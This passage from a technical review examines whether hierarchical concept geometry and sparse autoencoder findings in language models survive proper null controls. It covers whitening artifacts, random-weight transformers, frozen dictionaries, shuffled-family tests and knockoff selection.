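The method covers only concepts whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this excludes a relation as simple as Babe Ruth being a baseball player.

### What whitening does by itself

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied in *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* (2025) that the right angles and polytopes would appear for practically any set of concepts. Their argument about whitening has three steps:

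1. Whitening spreads the token vectors out as evenly as it can. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make them all orthogonal, apart from a small correction for subtracting the mean.
2. With orthogonal token vectors of equal length, invented hierarchies satisfy the theorem. Call the letters a, b and c "bleggs", and call a by itself a "lant". The "blegg" vector is the average of three unit vectors, so its dot product with the "lant" vector is 1/3. Its dot product with itself is also 1/3, so the difference between the two vectors is at right angles to "blegg".
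3. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be orthogonal. But cosines of about 0.022 are close enough for the relation to hold approximately.

(The reply writes the "blegg" vector as a sum of its tokens' vectors. The first relation fails for a sum, whose dot product with itself is 3, and holds for an average.)

The third step relies on the vectors being random, but after whitening it also holds for trained vectors. The whitened vectors w₁, w₂, … of the whole vocabulary have the identity matrix as their covariance, so the average of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all pairs is exactly d, and the average squared length is also d. If the lengths are similar, a typical cosine is about √d/d = 1/√d, whatever the model has learned. Only which pairs lie above or below that level can carry information about the model.

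The polytopes are even easier to get. Any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, and in 2,048 dimensions a few random points virtually always form a simplex. Another random point will almost certainly lie outside it.

Golechha and colleagues then ran the original code on five nonsense categories that should not have shown the same structure, each made of around 100 unrelated objects. These categories had the same right angles and simplices as the animal categories. The animal categories also kept this geometry when random vectors replaced Gemma's unembeddings. In a set of emotion words, "joy" and "sadness" were orthogonal, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

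The emotion result is less damaging than the other two because many contexts make both "joy" and "sadness" more likely as the next word, which gives a model some reason to represent them separately. The nonsense categories and random vectors are proper null controls, and they show that neither a right angle nor a simplex is evidence of a hierarchy.

### Which of the controls are informative

The conference version of the paper by Park and colleagues includes controls that Golechha and colleagues don't address. Arithmetic shows which of these controls could have detected a false hierarchy.

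One control replaces the true parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine moves far from zero. Random vectors would also produce this result. If the child's vector w and the random category's vector r are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between w − r and r is −0.71, because subtracting r from a vector with no component along r leaves a negative component. The control rules out that any child fits any parent, but it doesn't distinguish a hierarchy in meaning from one that exists only in the word lists.

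In another control, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembeddings but kept the word lists, and the right angles remained. They explain in an appendix that this happens because a child's words are a subset of its parent's. When token vectors are orthogonal, the "blegg" calculation works for any subset.

With simple averages, part of the result holds for any vectors at all. Suppose a parent's children divide up its words between them. The parent's vector is then the average of the children's vectors, weighted by their number of words, so the weighted average of

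ℓ(parent) · (ℓ(child) − ℓ(parent))

over the children is exactly zero. Individual children can still differ from zero, so the spread is informative while the average isn't. Park and colleagues use discriminant vectors instead of averages, but they note that the two are similar.

Their best control reduces the overlap between the lists by drawing a separate 70% sample of words for each category. The real vectors still gave cosines near zero, while the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2. For unrelated, orthogonal token vectors, the expected value is −0.24 when the child has half of its parent's words and −0.16 when it has a quarter, so sampling alone can account for the shift. The cosines for the real vectors stay near zero because words in the same category share a component, so two samples of them give nearly the same concept vector.

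This is good evidence that WordNet categories correspond to something in Gemma's unembeddings, and the held-out words support the same conclusion. But it is evidence of shared components more than of orthogonality. Testing for orthogonality would require showing that the cosines of individual children cluster more tightly around zero than those of size-matched random subsets of the parent's words.

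Researchers still use the transform. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), a study of how language models represent different languages, applies the same whitening before analysing hierarchy, so its angles need the same controls.

### Copies with the same covariance

Work on image encoders offers a way to check a statistic computed after whitening. Several research groups had treated the squared length of a whitened embedding as a measure of how likely an image is, on the grounds that the whitened coordinates look normally distributed. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, found that part of the published support was an identity. One study reported that the lengths had a standard deviation of 3.94, close to a "theoretical" value of 3.96. But whitening forces the average squared length to equal d, so

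(standard deviation of the length)² = d − (average length)²

for any data. The "theoretical" value came from putting the measured average into this formula. For a true normal distribution in 768 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.71.

For comparison, Ahnouch and Elaachak made clones, which are artificial datasets with the same mean and covariance as the real embeddings, and put both through the same steps. They estimated the whitening on one half of the data and measured the other half. For 5,000 photographs in the image encoder CLIP, the lengths of the whitened embeddings had a standard deviation of 5.99, against 1.02 for a normally distributed clone. Across all six encoders they tested, the standard deviation was 5.9 to 7.6 times the clone's. The extra spread reflects structure that whitening could not have produced, because the clones were whitened too.

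Their method also applies to concept vectors in language models, though they didn't study those. If random vectors are drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's unembeddings, whitening removes that covariance and leaves them looking like any other whitened normal sample. The random unembeddings of Golechha and colleagues are therefore a fair control for whitened angles, provided they were drawn from a normal distribution. Matching the covariance matters when a researcher reports angles without whitening, or estimates the whitening on separate data. Shuffling the real vectors controls for more, because it also preserves their uneven lengths.

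Ahnouch and Elaachak also measured how whitening changes the weight of different directions. In one version of CLIP, the 95 directions with the most variance carried 66% of the embeddings' squared length before whitening and 12% afterwards. The other 673 directions carried the rest. If Gemma's unembeddings behave similarly, a whitened cosine gives a lot of weight to directions along which they vary little before whitening. A categorical distinction concentrated in a few high-variance directions could then look much weaker than it is.

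### A hierarchy that comes from word co-occurrence

The dispute so far has been over whether the geometry reflects how the model handles concepts or whether whitening and high dimensions produce it. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) argue for a third explanation, that the geometry is real but follows from which words appear near each other in text.

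They start from the assumption that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often. For words i and j with frequencies Pᵢ and Pⱼ and a joint frequency Pᵢⱼ within a window of text, they define

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This is zero when the two words co-occur as often as chance predicts and positive when they co-occur more often. The assumption is that, apart from noise, M depends only on the number of steps between the words in the WordNet tree, and that it is positive and falls with this distance. In English Wikipedia, average M fell roughly as 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance).

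M matters because it largely determines the word vectors of word2vec, an early method that learns embeddings from nearby words. In a good approximation, the vectors consist of the leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. Nava and Wyart prove two things about these eigenvectors for a tree in which every word above the bottom level has two children:

- Each eigenvector can be chosen to be one of two types. It either depends only on a word's depth in the tree, or it contrasts the two branches below a single word and is zero everywhere outside them.
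- The largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth eigenvector whose entries all have the same sign. Among the leading contrasts, those that split taller subtrees have eigenvalues at least as large as those that split shorter ones.

The first point follows from symmetry. Swapping the two branches below a word leaves every distance in the tree unchanged, so for any word outside those branches, their contributions to a contrast cancel.

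In the tree where "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish", the fitted curve gives eigenvalues of 3.47 for the leading depth eigenvector, 2.71 for the contrast between plants and animals, and 1.80 for each of the two finer contrasts. The principal components of the word vectors therefore separate plants from animals first, then flowers from trees and birds from fish, and the calculation makes no assumptions about what a concept vector should do.

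To test this, Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each root word, and compared the leading eigenvectors predicted by the fitted curve with those of actual embeddings. They scored the overlap between the two sets of top k eigenvectors, which is 1 for a perfect match and k/15 for a random subspace. Word2vec-style vectors and Gemma-2B's whitened unembeddings both scored well above a baseline with shuffled words. The real trees also scored higher than a stricter baseline that kept the same 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions in the tree.

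The match also held for unembeddings that were centred but not whitened, so the objection to whitening doesn't apply to that result. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, though still above the baselines. That limits its relevance to dictionary learning, since most SAEs are trained on activations from middle layers.

Nava and Wyart then built artificial embeddings from the fitted curve alone and ran Park and colleagues' parent-child test on them. The cosines were again close to zero, though not exactly zero even without noise. None of the observations in this dispute distinguishes the co-occurrence model from Gemma.

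| Observation | Random or shuffled vectors | Co-occurrence model | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories form a simplex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refinements are at right angles to parents, using all words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, using separate 70% samples | No, about −0.2 | Nearly | Nearly |
| Held-out words match their category's vector | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sibling categories have a positive cosine | No | Yes | Yes |
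| Leading components split broad branches first | No | Yes | Largely |

By the definitions used here, the bottom four rows describe discovered structure, because their results don't hold when the vectors lack that structure. But they don't establish that the model has a mechanism for "is a kind of", since a model that had learned only which words occur together would produce the same results.

Nava and Wyart go too far when they conclude that function does not drive this organisation. They computed their artificial embeddings from distances in the WordNet tree, so the embeddings contained the tree from the start. The experiment shows that similarity falling with tree distance is enough to produce the right angles, but not that co-occurrence caused them in Gemma. Nava and Wyart acknowledge that their theory doesn't extend to how transformers train. A better test would use words for which the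 two explanations predict different results. "Dog" and "leash" often occur together but are far apart in WordNet, while a rare breed and a common one may be close in WordNet but seldom appear together.

### Methods that build orthogonality in

An SAE's user can't use any of this evidence if training pushed the directions apart. As noted earlier, training does this even in an ordinary SAE, for latents that fire together, when the encoder reuses the decoder's directions and has no bias. Three newer methods are designed to push directions apart.

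OrtSAE, which Korznikov and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a penalty on high cosines between latents' directions. To limit computation, it compares latents within groups instead of across the whole dictionary. The earlier animal and bird example shows why this should reduce absorption. The absorbed dictionary's two directions have a cosine of 0.71, so a penalty on the squared cosine would be 0.5 for that dictionary and zero for the faithful one. Absorption lowers the L1 penalty by only 0.59 on the 2% of tokens with a bird, or about 0.012 per token, so a fairly small weight on the new penalty is enough to give the faithful dictionary the lower loss. The penalty also discourages a composed "red triangle" latent, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each of its parts.

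Korznikov and colleagues report 65% less absorption and 15% less composition with OrtSAE than with traditional SAEs. These reductions are the reason to use it, especially where a general latent has to stay on in specific cases. But its users can't report as a finding that the model's features are nearly orthogonal or that the dictionary has few near-duplicates. Counting distinct latents is also partly circular if they are distinguished by a cosine threshold.

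Good reconstruction under an orthogonality penalty doesn't show that the model's own concept directions are nearly orthogonal. Thousands of random directions already fit into the space with small overlaps, so a dictionary can satisfy the penalty with little loss in reconstruction. The penalty can also distort the model's structure. If "bird" and "mammal" share an "animal" component, as they do in Gemma's unembeddings, latents for the full concepts should overlap. OrtSAE tends to remove the shared component from these latents, which is harmless only if another latent supplies it.

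H-SAE, the tree-shaped method described in the previous section, has a bi-orthogonality term in its loss. Bi-orthogonality relates encoder directions to decoder directions, and asks that

eᵢ · dⱼ = 0 whenever i and j are different latents

where eᵢ is the direction that latent i reads and dⱼ the direction that latent j writes. Reading one latent then picks up nothing from the others. This is a useful property for a one-pass encoder, since interference between latents is a main source of its errors. It can hold only approximately when there are more latents than dimensions. With m latents in n dimensions, and each eᵢ · dᵢ meant to equal 1, the squared deviations add up to at least m − n.

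The condition doesn't make the decoder directions orthogonal to each other or rule out absorption. In the animal and bird example, the absorbed dictionary writes along w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and can read along w₁ − w₂ and √2 w₂. Each reading direction is exactly orthogonal to the other latent's writing direction, so the absorbed dictionary meets the condition as well as the faithful one does. Low interference between an H-SAE's latents is therefore a design goal, not a finding about the network. Whether a parent's decoder direction is orthogonal to its child's refinement is a separate question, and testing it would require the same controls as for Gemma's unembeddings.

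### Matching pursuit and conditional orthogonality

The matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) replaces the one-pass encoder with a loop. Costa, Fel and colleagues introduced it in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), adapting an algorithm from classical sparse coding:

1. Set the residual r equal to the activation, less a bias.
2. Find the latent whose unit-length direction d has the largest dot product with r.
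3. Add z = r · d to that latent's activation level.
4. Replace r with r − zd, and return to step 2 until the error or the number of steps reaches a limit.

After step 4, the new residual's dot product with d is r · d − z, which is zero, so the residual is orthogonal to the last chosen direction on any input, including noise.

This guarantee makes the residual orthogonal only to the direction chosen at that step, and does not constrain the angle between latents. For example, if the activation is (1, 1) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the first step picks (0.6, 0.8) because it has the larger dot product with the activation, 1.4. This leaves a residual of (0.16, −0.12), which is orthogonal to (0.6, 0.8). The next step picks (1, 0) and leaves (0, −0.12), which is no longer orthogonal to (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between the two chosen directions is 0.6 throughout.

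The loop makes similar latents less likely to fire one after the other, even though the loss has no term for the cosine between them. Once the loop has used a direction, the residual is orthogonal to it. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 can then have a dot product with the residual of at most 0.31 times the residual's length, because only that much of the near-copy is orthogonal to the used direction.

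Costa and colleagues designed MP-SAE for hierarchies with what they call conditional orthogonality. Directions at different levels are orthogonal, like a parent and its child's refinement in Park and colleagues' account, but directions within a level may overlap. Suppose the refinement for "sparrow" under "bird" has a cosine of 0.9 with the refinement for "trout" under "fish". On an activation made up of "bird" plus "sparrow", a one-pass encoder that projects onto these directions gives "trout" a score of 0.9, nearly as high as the correct latents, and a TopK SAE with k = 3 would turn it on. Matching pursuit subtracts "bird" and "sparrow", which leaves no residual, so "trout" stays off.

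That is an advantage if networks reuse similar directions in different branches. An MP-SAE can also stop earlier on simple inputs, so the number of active latents can vary after training without training a new dictionary. It also reconstructs well on image encoders, which is another practical reason to use it.

Orthogonal residuals in an MP-SAE aren't evidence of conditional orthogonality in the network, because the matching pursuit loop produces them. The same is true of each new latent accounting for something the last one left out. The loop doesn't determine whether earlier latents are more general than later ones, because a strong specific feature can come first, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Finding that early latents are parents of later ones is therefore informative, but the angles between them need to be compared with those in an MP-SAE trained on a clone of the same activations. The loop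 doesn't prevent absorption either. On a bird token, the absorbed dictionary's second latent has a dot product of 1.41 with the activation, while the parent latent's is only 1, so matching pursuit picks the absorbing latent first, which leaves no residual for the parent latent.

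## Choosing a control that lacks the structure

A null control must lack the claimed structure but keep everything else that could produce the same score. A control that removes too much is easy to beat. For example, replacing a model's activations with white noise removes what the model learned, but it also removes words, grammar and topics, so a higher score on the real activations might reflect only the text. A control that still contains the structure makes a real finding look like an artifact.

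### Matching the control to the claim

The table covers five common controls. A result passes if it clearly exceeds what the same analysis gives on the control.

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves in | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized model weights | Everything the model learned | The text, the division into tokens, the architecture | Training the model contributed to the result |
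| Frozen random dictionary | Learned decoder (or encoder) directions | The trained model's activations, and the half of the SAE that still learns | Learning those directions contributed |
| Covariance-matched noise | Everything except means, variances and correlations | The overall shape of the cloud of activations | The result needs more than covariance |
| Shuffled parent-child assignment | The pairing of parents with children | The latents and the number of children per parent | These pairs are more closely related than random ones |
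| Shuffled labels | The link between inputs and labels | The activations, the codes, the label frequencies | The latents track the label |

Many claims need more than one control. Suppose a researcher claims that a model learned to place "bird" under "animal". Shuffling the pairs tests whether the latents for "bird" and "animal" belong together, but they might also belong together in an untrained network if both fire on the same words. Randomizing the weights tests that possibility.

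A fair shuffled control also trains a new SAE, with a random assignment and the gate in place. The gate gives every assigned pair 100% coverage, whether or not the pair is related. Shuffling the finished tree instead removes that guarantee only from the shuffled pairs, so an assigned pair would look highly significant even if the method had chosen it at random. Similarly, a control with randomized weights needs a dictionary trained on the randomized network, because one trained on the original model would reconstruct the random network's activations badly whatever they contained.

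### Dictionaries trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the first of these controls to Pythia, a public series of language models. They used sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 and 64 latents per dimension on five versions of each model:

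- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings and unembeddings kept;
- the model as its developers initialized it, before any training;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looks different every time.

For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from the texts that activated them. It then judged from each description whether the latent fired on the tokens marked in a text. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

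On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three randomized ones overlapped across layers. Only the version with fresh vectors fell close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and randomized models. At the smallest model sizes, randomized models scored noticeably worse than trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

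A high average interpretability score therefore can't be credited to what a large model learned, at least with this procedure. The two sets of latents may still differ. In the model before training, one latent at layer 12 fired on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, training equipment and running shoes. In a fully randomized model, a layer 20 latent fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", in a company name and in "Tony Stark". The judge can do well in both cases because a description that mentions the word is accurate, but a network can have either latent without understanding anything.

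Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of a latent's activation across token types, which is zero if the latent fires on only one type and rises as its activation spreads over more. In the trained models, entropy increased with depth. In the randomized models, it stayed lower, and latents with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. This evidence is preliminary, and entropy isn't the same as abstractness, since the fresh-vector version had the highest entropy of all though its latents were close to meaningless. Still, using entropy along with interpretability distinguished models that interpretability alone did not.

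Other measures can even favour the random network. One is targeted probe perturbation, from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with eight measures of SAE quality. It trains a probe for each of several classes, switches off the latents most relevant to one class, and gives a high score if only that class's probe becomes less accurate. Shi and colleagues report that this score is higher for dictionaries trained on a random transformer than for those trained on a real one. One plausible reason is that classes in a random network differ mainly in their words, so their latents hardly overlap, while classes in a trained model share concepts. Because the measure rewards separation between classes, the trained model would then score lower for having learned those shared concepts.

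The comparison can give a different result outside language. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that rare words in language often line up with concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. A random network is a more demanding control when single input symbols already carry the concept than when the network has to compute it.

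### Why a random network keeps the structure of its text

An untrained transformer still gives every occurrence of a token the same embedding. With thousands of dimensions, the random embeddings of different tokens are nearly orthogonal, and the transformer carries each embedding forward by adding every layer's output to it. The SAE for Pythia-6.9B has about 262,000 latents for the model's roughly 50,000 token types, enough to give each type about five latents of its own.

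More general sparse structure can also survive random weights. If an input is a sparse combination of directions plus a little noise, x = Dz + ε, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The random layer W changes the dictionary from D to WD but leaves the sparse code z unchanged. An SAE may therefore find the same sparse variables in the layer's output as in its input, provided W does not squash too many directions together.

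A transformer also has nonlinear steps, which this argument doesn't cover. Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data and unstructured Gaussian data through a random two-layer network, then trained SAEs on the outputs. The SAEs could reconstruct the two sets of outputs almost equally sparsely. When the inputs were real word vectors, the random network's outputs were easier to code sparsely than the vectors themselves. A random network may therefore add apparent sparsity as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

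The fresh-vector version suggests that the interpretability scores depend mainly on word identity. Scores collapsed in that version, which kept the trained weights but not consistent word identity, whereas they held up in the randomized models, which kept word identity but not the trained weights. The comparison is slightly uneven because random input vectors are unlike anything the trained model has processed, so its weights were unlikely to compute anything useful from them.

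### Freezing parts of the dictionary

A researcher can also keep the trained model and take the learning out of the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, who also report poor recovery of known features on synthetic data, tried three designs:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
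- A frozen encoder scores each latent with a fixed random projection, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension, and compared them with ordinary SAEs. In the main results, for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, the best frozen version scored 0.87 on automated interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The probing score measures how well the single most relevant latent detects a labelled concept, such as a text's language or sentiment.

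No one frozen SAE achieved all of these. The table gives averages over three seeds at an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder, uniformly random directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

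The frozen decoder that does well at probing does badly at editing, and the soft-frozen one does the reverse. Matching the covariance also matters. Between the two frozen decoders, drawing the random directions from a distribution with the activations' covariance raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57, though the decoder learned nothing further.

Scores also need to be compared with a baseline. The editing test, RAVEL, measures whether an edit can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. Its score averages how often the target changes and how often everything else stays the same, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. Relative to that baseline, the frozen decoders achieved only about a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement. At layer 19, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and every frozen version scored between 0.49 and 0.51.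 Neither kind worked at that layer, so their similar scores are not evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

Probing also has a baseline above chance. Karvonen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.65 for probing raw activation channels at the same layer, without a dictionary. The frozen encoder's 0.64 is no better than this baseline, and the trained SAE's 0.72 is modestly better. The two groups ran their tests separately, so small differences between these numbers may not mean much.

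The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest of the frozen designs, but it is only partly random. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

where d₀ is the random start and u is any direction orthogonal to it, which training is free to choose. Each latent can thus have a cosine of about 0.6 with a useful direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a typical random cosine is about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has essentially no chance of lying within 0.8 of a given feature, which is correct, but it rules out close alignment and leaves room for a good deal of partial alignment.

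Their ablation suggests that this room matters. As they tightened the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68, and with a completely frozen decoder it was 0.56. They describe the scores as largely stable across the three settings, but with the frozen decoder included, the editing results look more like an effect that fades as the learned part shrinks, though probing showed no such trend.

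The significance tests also favour the trained SAEs more than the headline result does. Across two architectures, five frozen variants and three model layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. If training made no difference, a 5% threshold would produce one or two significant wins in 30. The comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same trained SAEs. With only three seeds each, a non-significant result is also weak evidence that the trained and frozen SAEs perform equally well.

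Learning the directions improves results on these measures, usually by a small amount, so a score such as 0.90 for interpretability means little without the frozen decoder's score for comparison. The gap is wider on some tests. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on the earlier task of working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Editing that behaviour with a few latents worked markedly worse with a frozen decoder than with a trained one. Researchers would do well to check that an evaluation can distinguish a trained decoder from a frozen one before choosing it.

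### A shuffled-sibling test, worked through

Frozen dictionaries and random networks don't test whether a particular hierarchy is real. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used shuffled families to test this in *HiPACE*. They study when a dictionary will represent a family such as {apple, banana, pear} by one shared "fruit" direction. They call this absorption, but it differs from the effect described earlier, in which a specific latent keeps a general one from firing.

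Their theory gives each child the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is shared by the family, the rᵢ are orthogonal to v and to each other, and α measures how loose the family is. If k children are active together, coding them separately costs λk in sparsity penalty and leaves no error. Coding them with v alone costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The shared code is cheaper when

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, the break-even penalty is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four. Looser families need a higher penalty before sharing becomes worthwhile.

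To look for this in real dictionaries, Zhang and colleagues examined public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M using families from WordNet. For each family, they computed a gap, defined as how well decoder directions match the family's shared direction minus how well they match the children's individual directions. The theory predicts that this gap correlates negatively with the break-even penalty across families.

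The choice of statistic took some searching. They had preregistered a different measure, based on which latent fires most strongly for each word, and set a correlation of −0.6 or lower as success. It came out at +0.41, which they traced to family size. They then developed the gap measure on 50 families, froze every step of the analysis, and ran it on new families that shared no parent categories or words with the first set. The correlations, controlling for family size, were:

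| Layer | Families used for development | Holdout families |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 11 | −0.93 | −0.91 |

These numbers would be hard to trust without the holdout, because the researchers had also chosen a different way of computing the family direction for each layer. They fixed those choices before scoring new families, which removes most of that worry. The frozen filters kept only 41 of the 80 holdout families at layer 11, so the result there covers a narrower set.

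The shuffled control replaced each family's children with words from other families, kept the family sizes where possible, and recomputed the correlation. None of the 200 shuffles on the development set or the 500 on the holdout matched the real correlations (reported p = 0.005 and p = 0.002, respectively).

Those are the smallest values the procedure can return. If the real grouping were no different from a shuffled one, the real correlation and the N shuffled correlations would be N + 1 interchangeable numbers, each equally likely to be the most extreme. When b shuffles are at least as extreme as the real result, the p-value is

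p = (b + 1) / (N + 1)

and since b can't be negative, p is at least 1/(N + 1). That is 1/201, or 0.005, for 200 shuffles and 1/501, or 0.002, for 500. The holdout's smaller p-value comes entirely from the extra shuffles and doesn't mean stronger evidence. A researcher who tests 100 hierarchies and divides the usual 5% threshold by 100 needs at least 1,999 shuffles for each, or no result could ever pass. At the floor, it is more useful to report how far the real value lies from the spread of the shuffled ones.

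The comparison with shuffled groups can give a negative result. At layer 11, a version of the statistic based on the family's average direction fell inside the shuffled range (p = 0.108). But shuffling changes more than the family relationships. Zhang and colleagues note that they did not match the real and shuffled groups on word frequency, decoder norm, depth in WordNet or spelling similarity.

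Real families also range from tight to loose, while the shuffled groups, which are made of unrelated words, are probably all loose. If their looseness barely varies, it can't correlate strongly with anything, even if arithmetic linking the two measures produced the correlation in the real families. Testing groups of unrelated words chosen to be as tight as the real families would settle whether it did.

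The link to the formula is even weaker. A token such as "apple" normally contains one member of its family, and the shared code never has an advantage when k = 1. The real-data analysis substitutes family size for k and then controls for family size, so it mainly tests the effect of looseness. The results support ordering families by looseness more strongly than they support the particular boundary.

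The researchers also added directions to the model's activations at layer 6 and measured the change in its preference for the parent category. The family's shared direction raised the preference score by a median of 0.0523, and its reverse lowered it by 0.0474. Random directions changed the score by less than 0.001, which rules out a general disturbance as the cause. Only the comparison with a child's direction could test whether the parent direction is special, and the child's direction also raised the score by 0.0523. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to the family's subspace as a whole.

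### Testing hundreds of latents at once

Searching a large dictionary for the latent that best matches a label produces false findings by chance. Among 73,728 independent latents with no relation to a label, the best one would typically have a correlation of about 0.14 with it over 1,000 examples. A shuffled-label control accounts for this if the researcher repeats the whole search after each shuffle. Shuffling the labels only for the latent already chosen compares the best match in the whole dictionary with the correlation a single latent would have by chance.

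When the aim is a list of relevant latents, knockoffs can limit the share of false entries. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies them to sentiment in film reviews, using an SAE for Pythia-70M. A knockoff is an artificial partner for a latent. It has the same correlations with the other latents, but the procedure generates it without looking at the labels. The steps are:

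1. Keep the 512 latents with the highest average activation, out of 32,768.
2. Generate a knockoff for each.
3. Train one sentiment classifier on all 1,024 columns.
4. Subtract the size of each knockoff's coefficient from the size of its latent's coefficient. Call the result W.
5. Find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and select the latents with W ≥ t.

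A latent that adds nothing is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false selections. Enkhbayar obtained a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 latents, which implies that at most 11 had a W of −0.158 or lower. If the assumptions hold, the expected share of false selections is at most 10%.

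The assumptions are doubtful here because the knockoffs come from a normal distribution, while SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the selected latents is active on about 5% of the sentences, but its knockoff is nonzero on nearly all of them. The two aren't interchangeable, so the 10% limit is approximate at best.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* also concludes that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal. The method can't establish this, because it limits false selections but not omissions. It also tests only whether a latent adds information beyond the other 511. If feature splitting has produced two near-copies of a sentiment latent, each adds almost nothing once the other is present, and the test may miss both. The reported 5.4-fold separation between selected and rejected latents adds no support, because splitting any set of numbers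 at a threshold separates the groups.

Even a correctly selected latent is only associated with the label. The word "terrible" predicts a negative review in any network that keeps words distinct, so latents from a transformer with random weights could pass the same test. Knockoffs replace the shuffled-label control when there is a long list of latents to test, but a claim about what the model learned still needs a control with randomized weights.

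### Writing the decision rule first

A control's result is open to dispute if nobody has said beforehand what would count as losing to it. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of deciding this early. Its method matches items across two systems that write them differently, such as a theorem stated in the proof languages Lean and Metamath. It turns each item into an SAE code, gives rare latents more weight, and ranks candidates by cosine similarity.

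They planned the control after getting their main results, but they wrote down how they would interpret it before running it. They replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width and set its threshold to give nearly the same average L0. If the learned dictionary was significantly better on at least 12 of 16 results, they would keep their claim about learned features. If the random one was within noise of the learned one on at least 8, they would describe their contribution as the weighting of sparse codes.

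The learned dictionary did better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The table gives mean reciprocal rank for some of the tasks with Gemma-2-9B. A mean reciprocal rank of 1 means the correct match always comes first.

| Task | Random, weighted | Learned, weighted | Random, unweighted | Learned, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean to Isabelle | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Lean to HOL Light | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
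| Lean to Metamath | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Russian to English terms | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

These gaps are far wider than those between frozen and trained SAEs on the standard measures. They are widest for HOL Light and Metamath, which look less like Lean in notation than Isabelle does. The learned dictionary's advantage also depends on the weighting. Without weighting, the random dictionary did better on Metamath and on Russian terms. The unweighted codes were dominated by latents that fire almost everywhere, including one labelled "mathematical or programming notation" that is active on 99% of ordinary text tokens. A decision rule should therefore specify the whole analysis, including any processing of the SAE's codes.

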